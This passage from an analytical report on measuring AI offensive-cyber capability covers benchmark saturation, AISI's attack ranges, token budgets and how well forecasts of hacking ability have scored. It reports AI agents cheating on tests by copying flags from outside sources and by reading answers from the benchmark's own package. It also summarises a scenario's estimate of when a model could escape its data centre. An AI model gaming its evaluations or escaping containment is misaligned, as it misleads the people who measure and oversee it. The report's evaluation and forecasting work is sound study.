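The way researchers count attempts matters even more. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try will average about 10% over 30 attempts, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. AI World, a news site, describes Opus 4.6's result as about 100% when one success in 30 attempts was enough. The summary of the Mythos system card lists the same result as a perfect average, which is a much stronger claim. Mythos Preview's perfect score was an average of single attempts, so the benchmark was certainly saturated by April 2026.

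Zhang, Perry and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come", partly by adding new tasks, but the original tasks stayed relevant for less than two years. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a similar complaint from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years were "saturated in months".

### Remembered and copied answers

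Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite a result from the original study of NYU's puzzles that suggests models may remember published solutions. Claude 3 beat the median human score on puzzles from the 2022 final but earned no points on those from 2023, which were too recent to be in its training data.

To avoid this problem, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested AI on puzzles from five online contests in 2025 while the contests were still running. It paired each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with each of two agent programs, and ran the same six combinations on 180 of NYU's old puzzles for comparison. Each combination had three attempts per puzzle and could spend about $3 on each. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the live ones.

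All six combinations shared one team account, so human players saw one additional team on the scoreboard instead of six. Software between the agents and the contest server forwarded only the first correct flag for each puzzle and tracked each agent's progress separately, so one agent's success couldn't help another.

The live puzzles may have been harder. CTFtime's ratings suggest the two sets of contests were broadly similar in difficulty, but these ratings are rough and apply to whole contests rather than individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of leaked solutions.

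Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much memory mattered. They reran one of the agents on the old puzzles, with two of the models, and told it to rely only on its own reasoning. Its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. In the live contests, the same agent and models averaged 5.4%. If the instruction removed the benefit of remembered solutions and had no other effect, memory would explain slightly less than half of the original gap between the old puzzles and the live contests. But an instruction can't erase what a model has memorized, and this one also told it not to use "any pre-trained knowledge", which might have discouraged it from using ordinary expertise.

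Web access made the old puzzles even less reliable. One agent solved 24.1% of them with a search tool and 12.6% without it. Human players search the web too, so some of this improvement may be legitimate, but Lee and colleagues found 71 attempts to cheat in the agent's logs. In 63 of these, the agent copied a flag from an outside source. On one puzzle, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the same behaviour in all five recent models that AISI tested on flag-finding tasks.

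The three models ranked in the same order on old and live puzzles. A benchmark that overstates what models can do may therefore still show which is better.

Memorized solutions probably contributed little to Cybench's 2024 results, because nearly all the tasks that models solved were newer than their training data (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception). By 2026, any model's training data could have included solutions to all 40 tasks, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise to 100%. At NeuroGrid in November 2025, where the challenges were new, the best AI team solved 32 of 36, although with a person supervising.

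### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also make AI look weaker than it is. In the Cybench experiments, giving models a more flexible command line raised the number of tasks Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from seven to eight but lowered GPT-4o's from seven to four. The set-up affected the result, as in the campus experiment, although the numbers are small enough that chance may explain some of the difference.

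Results also depend on how much computing a model can use, which AI developers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists results from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, which takes seven steps to defeat. Claude Opus 4.6 completed on average 0.1 steps with a limit of 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with a limit of 100 million.

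Some models fail because they avoid the task. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Cybench, in which the model gave general advice about how to solve a puzzle without trying to solve it. The report tested four models that anyone can download, allowed ten attempts per task, and found that they solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks. It took these scores as a sign of the limits of frontier models, but they mostly showed the limits of the four models tested, since Anthropic's best models were solving nearly every Cybench task by early 2026.

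Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives saturation as one reason people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The other was that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic then gave selected partners a much stronger version under the same name.

A test can also become much less useful well before scores reach 100%. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs, Meta's Muse Wonder led in November with 80% at $3.66 per test. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75% at $0.05 per test. The cheaper model may be almost as good at these tasks, but the small gap doesn't show how the two would compare on harder ones.

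### AISI's first two ranges

A puzzle usually tests one skill. In a cyber range, a model has to plan an entire attack, use what it learns at one stage in the next, and recover when something fails. AISI says experts build its ranges as chains of flaws across several computers. The model starts with access to the network, so a range doesn't test whether it could get that access.

Until April 2026, no model had completed either of AISI's ranges. That month, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later gave the figure as three in ten.

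AISI then tested the stronger version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But going from no complete attacks to several within a few months is a large change.

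These networks were much easier targets than a well-defended company's network. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

AISI also compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the downloadable models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The gap affects the risk of harm because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or reliably enforce its safeguards. AISI warned, though, that the trend doesn't show whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

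### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard security practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately included a way in to the earlier ranges but did not do so here, so the models had to find their own route to administrator control of the research network.

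On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. The result was widely reported the next day. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the models' typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
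|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

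The results are much more consistent than those from the first two ranges. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs. AISI also reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). He did not say how much longer, so the expectation is hard to grade. AISI also had good reasons to want the range to last.

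Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody monitored the network or responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, although this may have made the test harder in some ways because there were fewer places to attack.

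The most important flaw in the test was a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords, but they skipped part of the intended attack. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to measure the stages separately.

The models might also have done better with internet access, which they lacked, or with a better agent program, a larger budget or help from a human expert. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The test is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can attack a fairly well-secured network that nobody is watching, but it doesn't show whether they could avoid detection by a competent security team.

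### How fast the time horizon grew

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes a time horizon for hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines it as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The tasks are self-contained problems such as reverse engineering. AISI measured their length by timing experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

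Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This doesn't contradict Palisade's estimate of about an hour for earlier agents, because Palisade used a 50% success rate, different tasks and different human times.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

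The February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software tasks. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent because they include many of the same models.

The bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. The suite therefore can't show how long a task must be before these models regularly fail.

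AISI also underestimates what the models can do because it limits their tokens. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Newer models benefit more from larger budgets, so the limit probably lowers their measured ability more, and progress may have been faster than the published trend.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Both this estimate and AISI's predate GPT-6 Astra, so neither includes the models that solved Zero Energy.

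### Tests on real software

Benchmarks and ranges don't settle whether models can find and exploit flaws in software that people use. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in 2026 where officials used frontier models to search its public code. It warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real flaws.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built its FrontierCyber benchmark on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no attack route worked out in advance. Some challenges require a model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor.

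| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other model on all but the Elite challenges, which neither could solve. Both models did slightly or considerably better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's labels don't closely match how difficult the challenges are for AI. In 2024, Cybench's first solve times were a better guide. They almost perfectly separated the tasks models could solve from those they couldn't.

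Another benchmark, ExploitBench, tests language models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards exploiting them inside the browser's protections. In 2016, Mayhem similarly found thousands of bugs in ordinary programs but produced working exploits for only a small fraction.

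ExploitBench was also saturated quickly. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on the original version and 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. As with CTFusion, the drop could be because the model had memorized published solutions, because the newer flaws were harder, or both. But 39% on recent flaws in real software is impressive, and a 2024 model that struggled with 15-minute puzzles would probably have scored close to zero.

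Models have also found flaws outside of tests. AI World reports that Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a bug that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. These discoveries show that the ability is useful in practice, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because they leave out the searches that found nothing.

These results broadly agree with the contest record. In both, AI improved rapidly and did much better on easy and moderately difficult problems than on the hardest ones. Claude solved most of picoCTF in 2025 but nothing in the DEF CON qualifier, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of Irregular's Easy challenges but none of its Elite ones. The tests on real software also agree with the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, where every finalist found at least one flaw that nobody had planted.

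The contests were less useful for dating the largest recent improvement. GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on both Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, but no major contest in autumn 2026 clearly ranked an autonomous agent against people working without AI. Someone who followed only contest results might still have been relying on Codegate in July, where the "AI hacker" came 18th.

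## 2024 to 2026: forecasts with numbers and how they scored

Most predictions made before 2024 lacked a number, a deadline or both, so nobody could grade them properly. At the end of 2024, hundreds of people answered a survey whose questions had both. One question was about hacking puzzles, and another was about how OpenAI would rate its own models' hacking ability.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, created the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

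Most participants heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Despite these expectations, the typical participant underestimated AI's progress in hacking.

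### The Cybench forecast

Respondents predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 31 December 2025 on Cybench, the set of 40 puzzles from professional contests. According to the survey, the best score so far was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. Respondents therefore predicted 27 of the 47 percentage points of improvement, or 57%.

Percentage points are an awkward unit for a test with a maximum score. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of unsolved tasks, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Log-odds account for this difference. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share unsolved.

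| | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting score | 35% | 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Median forecast | 62% | 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63 | 0.49 |
| Outcome | 82% | 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.56 | 1.52 |

On this scale, the median forecast implied a rise of 1.11, which was 52% of the actual rise of 2.14.

Part of the error came from the survey's use of an outdated score. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know this while the survey was running. If respondents had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, their median would have been 71%, and they would have missed by 11 points instead of 20. The outdated score could therefore explain nearly half of the miss, though respondents might not have reasoned that way.

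The outcome is also slightly uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks out of 39 rather than 40, because Anthropic had not set up the last one. With all 40, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the missing task hardly matters. Anthropic later reported 89% for the same model, but on only 35 tasks.

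Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained it. The average over the survey's seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. As a group, respondents were not very overconfident, although seven closely related questions about one year of AI progress are a small sample.

### Why the median was too low

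Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and suggests two main reasons. One is that respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend. They said the benchmark looked hard but did not explain how that led to their forecasts.

Extrapolating would have been difficult, though, because there was so little data. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 17.5%, and the October version had scored 35%. A straight line through those two points on the log-odds scale reaches about 93% by the end of 2025, which would have been 11 points too high but still a better forecast than 62%.

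The other reason is that many respondents expected AI developers not to publish high scores, since a good result on a hacking benchmark might suggest that a model was dangerous and attract scrutiny. This concern had some basis. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that nobody had publicly tested OpenAI's o3 on Cybench. OpenAI had instead reported results on its own set of professional-level puzzles, where o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and its Deep Research agent 70%.

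But the forecast was about the best score from any developer, so only one company had to publish its score, and Anthropic did. A forecaster who thought each of three leading companies had an independent 60% chance of hiding its score should have put the chance of all three doing so at only 22%.

### The other benchmarks

The survey included four other benchmarks, and the median did better on all of them.

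| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as share of actual rise |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing issues in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
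| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The survey's FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, in the middle of the survey. The median forecast was below 24% among people who answered before the announcement and somewhat too high among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors roughly cancelled out.

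The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. Some respondents argued that developers tune their models for this benchmark because they like to advertise the results. If the written explanations are typical, respondents raised their forecasts for a score that companies wanted to advertise and lowered them for one that companies might want to hide, and both adjustments made the median less accurate.

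Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Cotra finished third overall even though her estimate for the hacking benchmark Cybench, registered on 13 December 2024, was too high.

AI Futures Project staff were particularly good at forecasting Cybench results compared with other respondents, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The highest-ranked staff member who shared their name came tenth of 413. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his forecasts anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

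### A forecast about OpenAI's risk rating

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated each model's dangerous abilities, before safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. The cybersecurity rating was low when the survey opened. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would report a rating of medium or higher by the end of 2025. Deep Research reached medium in the first few months of 2025.

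The median forecast has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but worse than the 0.04 for an 80% forecast.

Respondents had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as technical progress, because a "yes" required OpenAI to test a sufficiently capable model, judge that it met the threshold and publish the rating. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a capable model and a 75% chance that OpenAI would then report it. Another gives a 60% chance of a capable model and is certain that OpenAI would report it. They disagree, but both answer 60%, and the outcome can't show which of them was right about the technology.

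The company can also change the scale. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its framework and dropped persuasion as a category, which left the survey's persuasion question without an answer. If Deep Research had come out that summer, the cybersecurity question might have been hard to settle too.

Two other risk questions did resolve, both as "yes". The median forecasts were 65% for a rise in the autonomy rating and 30% for a rise in the rating for biological and similar weapons. The average Brier score for the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

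The creator of a question on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, noticed a similar problem. Traders were betting on whether somebody would credit an AI agent with autonomously discovering a new software vulnerability. The creator thought the question was about "attribution norms more than capability", since researchers might describe the agent as just their tool.

### AI 2027's hacking forecast

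In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 through the same training that teaches it to write code and browse the web. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives numerical estimates of this hacking ability.

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
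|---|---:|---:|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours |

Dean got the Cybench figures by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. Many survey respondents had not attempted this extrapolation. Dean's forecast for December 2025 was two points too low, while the survey's median was 20 points too low.

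Dean had the advantage of publishing about three months after the survey closed. The forecast was for the best model inside any American company, which Dean expected to be ahead of any public model. The public score reached 82%, so the best internal model may have beaten the forecast by more than two points.

Progress was then clearly faster than the curve. In April 2026, eight months before Dean's date, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100% on 35 of the tasks. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the model at 100%.

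The hacking horizon is much harder to grade. Dean defines it as the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a team of five top professionals. Dean's estimate starts from the hardest Cybench puzzle, which took the fastest team about 25 hours. Contest puzzles always have a solution, but a team attacking a real system may follow several routes that lead nowhere. Dean assumed that a team would typically need to try about five approaches and divided 25 hours by five, so a perfect Cybench score corresponds to a five-hour horizon.

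Nobody has timed teams of five on a representative set of real hacking tasks, so there is no result to compare with this forecast. The closest evidence may be The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take one expert 20 hours. The stronger version of Mythos Preview defeated it in six of ten attempts. Five experts who could divide the work perfectly would need four hours, which is roughly in line with Dean's figure for December 2026. But The Last Ones is a single network without active defenders, and the forecast was about hacking tasks in general.

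The numbers for after 2026 depend mainly on another assumption, that hacking ability grows in step with AI's ability to speed up AI research. Dean used the results to estimate when a model could take over its own servers. About ten participants in a security workshop had estimated that escaping from a well-protected data centre would require a horizon of roughly 300 days. If the factor of five is wrong, the scenario's escape date changes too.

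*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own scenario, judged AI's hacking abilities "very strong" when it assisted humans but said it was unclear how good AI was on its own. This fairly described the public evidence at the time, since even the AI teams at NeuroGrid had people supervising them. It became outdated in April 2026, when Mythos Preview first carried out the whole attack on The Last Ones by itself.

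The authors also estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over all its numerical predictions. A later post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised this to 70–90%. Both averages would have been too low for hacking. Dean allowed 24 months for Cybench scores to go from 40% to 100%, but it took about 16, which is one and a half times the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than predicted, with a best score of 74.5% by mid-2025 against the authors' forecast of 85%.

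The survey and scenario forecasts both overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, though Dean's Cybench forecast for 2025 was only slightly too low. Some survey respondents also worked on the scenario, and Dean had helped create the survey, so the shared errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than they would be from two separate groups.

### Early and late prices

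Prediction markets carried copies of the survey's questions. The rules in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* allowed an AI up to ten attempts per task, because human teams can usually submit more than one answer. The AI could not cost more than human solvers would, and the organisers could adjust a score if the solutions had leaked into the AI's training data.

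One version of this market used a currency that traders could exchange for cash prizes. Manifold closed it on 13 February 2025, so its final prices date from more than ten months before the deadline.

| Score | Price |
|---|---:|
| 47.5% or less | 12% |
| 50–60% | 9% |
| 62.5–72.5% | 17% |
| 75–85% | 20% |
| 87.5–97.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 19% |

The outcome fell in the 75–85% range. Prices for the lower ranges added up to 38%, so the traders' median forecast was about 80%. This was much closer to the outcome than the survey's median, but only seven people had traded, and they had seen o3, which a third of the survey's ranked respondents had not.

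The prices were nearly equal across the six ranges, so the traders had little idea which would win. The prices scored 0.78 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, while equal chances for each range would have scored 0.83.

Metaculus ran a copy of the question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, and its final estimate of 82.6% was nearly perfect. That estimate has almost no value as a forecast, because forecasters could update it as results came in. On Manifold, one trader calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, already seemed to have solved at least 30 of the tasks, and bet accordingly.

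Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. *Forecasted Questions* records their consensus as 20% on 12 January and 15% about a month later. The initiative reports a final figure of 4%, and no such attack happened.

The Brier scores for those three forecasts are 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0016. The last is 25 times better than the first, but much of that improvement happened because less time was left for an attack. The outcome is also weak evidence of what AI could do, because the rules excluded attacks by criminals without ties to a state and attacks that defenders blocked.

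### Contest wins and the questions for 2026

No prediction market or expert panel appears to have asked whether an autonomous AI would win a major hacking contest. Such a question would have tested Walker's and Schneier's predictions directly. By 2026 it would have been hard to word, because the DEF CON qualifier required people to lead the work and human teams at other contests were using the same AI agents as the autonomous entrants.

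The public forecasts closest to this topic concern AI misbehaviour, general ability or harm. Fourteen forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025). Their median answer was July 2028, and they gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Such an event need not involve hacking, and if none occurs, the forecast can't be scored until the end of 2050.

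A related panel offers an earlier test, though for software tasks in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added a result for Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still running, so the medians may mix early forecasts with better-informed late ones.

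AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It announced benchmark scores, revenues, AI's effect on productivity, and public opinion as the subjects, and seems to have dropped hacking. A repeat of the Cybench question would have been useless within weeks, because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated the benchmark in February.

One of the new questions, copied on Manifold as *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, covers AI research problems. Another, copied as *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, covers an index of general ability, which could easily fail to show a jump in hacking alone. Both remain open until the end of December.

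Cybench is hard to replace. The best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked instead at how many vulnerabilities 21 organisations had published over time. It found a huge spike around the release of Mythos Preview. Forecasters could predict this count, which concerns real software. But the count also depends on how hard companies look for flaws and how many they disclose, so a forecast of it would again be partly a forecast of what companies decide.

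## Which predictions held, and what that implies for dangerous capabilities

Most of the early predictions about hacking machines were right in one sense and wrong in another, because "machines beat humans" can mean at least four things. Three of those things have happened, spread over nearly ten years, and one still hasn't.

### Four ways to beat human hackers

The easiest milestone is to be ahead of some elite teams for part of a contest. Mayhem did this in August 2016, when it was ahead of several DEF CON finalists before finishing last.

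Finishing ahead of most active teams in an open contest is harder for a machine. Seven agents did so in March 2025, placing between 20th and 66th of 158 active teams in AI vs Humans. A month earlier, Claude had placed tenth of 28 in a student defence contest, but under easier conditions.

By April 2026, a team using agents had come first in an open contest, at BSidesSF. Shapira (2026), a security researcher who plays in such contests, reports in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that the winner, Veria Labs, solved all 52 challenges, but that 16 of the 688 teams tied for the maximum score and a tiebreak decided the winner. The people on the Veria Labs team had built the agents, and it's unclear how much they steered them during play. No strictly autonomous entry in the public record has come first against human teams.

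The hardest feat is winning the DEF CON final unaided, which no machine had done by December 2026. People won the August 2026 final, and the rules of its qualifier appear to have excluded unaided machines.

### The grades

The table compares five predictions with those dates.

| Prediction | Ahead of some elite teams for a time (August 2016) | Ahead of most active teams (March 2025) | First in an open contest (by April 2026, with human operators) | DEF CON title, unaided (not by December 2026) |
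|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Soon" (Walker, December 2014) | No grade: took 20 months | No grade: took 10 years | No grade: took 11 years | No grade: 12 years so far |
| "Seven to ten years" (anonymous observer, August 2015) | Six years too late | Right | Too early by less than a year | Too early |
| "At least a decade" (Bilzor, August 2015) | Wrong | Wrong by five months | Right | Right |
| "About a decade" (Schneier, after the 2016 contests) | Had already happened | About right | Right | Undecided |
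| "Always" (anonymous hacker, August 2015) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not refuted |

Walker was talking about "the world series of hacking", so the last column fits his words best. Few people would call 12 years "soon", but he set no deadline, so we can't say exactly when his prediction became wrong.

The observer's forecast was the best of those that gave a range of dates, because agents beat most of the active teams in a flag-counting contest five months before its range ended.

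Bilzor meant unrestricted hacking rather than a contest, so none of the columns matches his prediction. He was right in that sense, because no machine could do that by August 2025. More than a year later, GPT-6 Astra still solved none of the Elite challenges in Irregular's tests on real systems. But "at least a decade" is a cautious claim because it sets no upper limit.

Schneier expected machines to win "routinely". By late 2025 agents were regularly beating most of the field in online contests, but one first place, decided on a tiebreak, does not amount to winning routinely. If the winning entry must also be autonomous, Schneier's rating in the table changes from "right" to "undecided", and the observer's changes from a near miss to a clear miss.

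The "always" row lists the anonymous hacker's prediction as humans always winning, but the hacker claimed only that some classes of challenge, such as logic errors, would always be beyond machines. Because that claim has no end date, later results could disprove it but never confirm it.

Some evidence suggests that the hacker at least picked a difficult class. Shapira describes a 2026 study, *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs: A Second Look*, in which agents attempted 30 new web puzzles covering 14 types of flaw. The best agents solved 19. They repeatedly had trouble with business logic (the rules about what an application should let its users do), which is close to the hacker's example. The main obstacle was recognising the flaw. The agents' planner identified the right flaw in 23 puzzles, and only four of those attempts failed.

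Several other predictions, including Grandgenett's and those in the two CSET reports, had no clear deadline, so nobody can grade them. In 2022 Schneier also wrote that the Chinese military, not DARPA, would be the first to learn whether he was right. DARPA announced a new contest a year later, but the results of the Chinese contests aren't public, so nobody can grade that prediction either.

Walker made the only early prediction with a clear event and date. In August 2016, the day before the contest began, he said that any finish for Mayhem except last place would be shocking, and Mayhem finished last.

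### How much the grades can show

There are very few predictions here, and they aren't independent. Four of the people quoted spoke to the same reporter at the same convention, and the observer said DARPA's talk there had been impressive. Two of the four were anonymous, so nobody can check their other forecasts.

Journalists also chose the quotations. Defense One headlined its article "Hackers to Military: Replace Us With Robots? Ha!", and a reporter with that story in mind may have left out duller or more hesitant answers. Nextgov printed one striking sentence from Walker's talk. Schneier described his own guess in 2022, about five years after making it, and people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to what later happened than they were.

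Luck could also explain the best result. A three-year window placed at random within the 20 years after August 2015 would have had a roughly 18% chance of including March 2025. The chance of a hit is higher if a grader accepts any of four meanings of "beat". The observer's success is therefore only slight evidence of skill.

### Do the errors have a pattern?

The early predictions erred in both directions. Everyone who gave a date was too pessimistic about a temporary lead over elite teams, and the observer was too optimistic about the DEF CON title. Forecasts made from 2022 onwards are more useful because many included numbers. They offer some support for three explanations of why people misjudge AI progress.

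Machines were absent from public contests against people for years and then improved very quickly. In April 2025 Claude solved no challenges in the DEF CON qualifier. In 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and then the Astra models, did much better than earlier trends suggested. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while its predecessor solved 34. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised even the AI Security Institute.

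Part of this suddenness comes from tests that count only complete success, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can then greatly raise the success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in the institute's simulated corporate network, and a model that fails any step has to stop. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 3% of runs (0.9³²). At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%.

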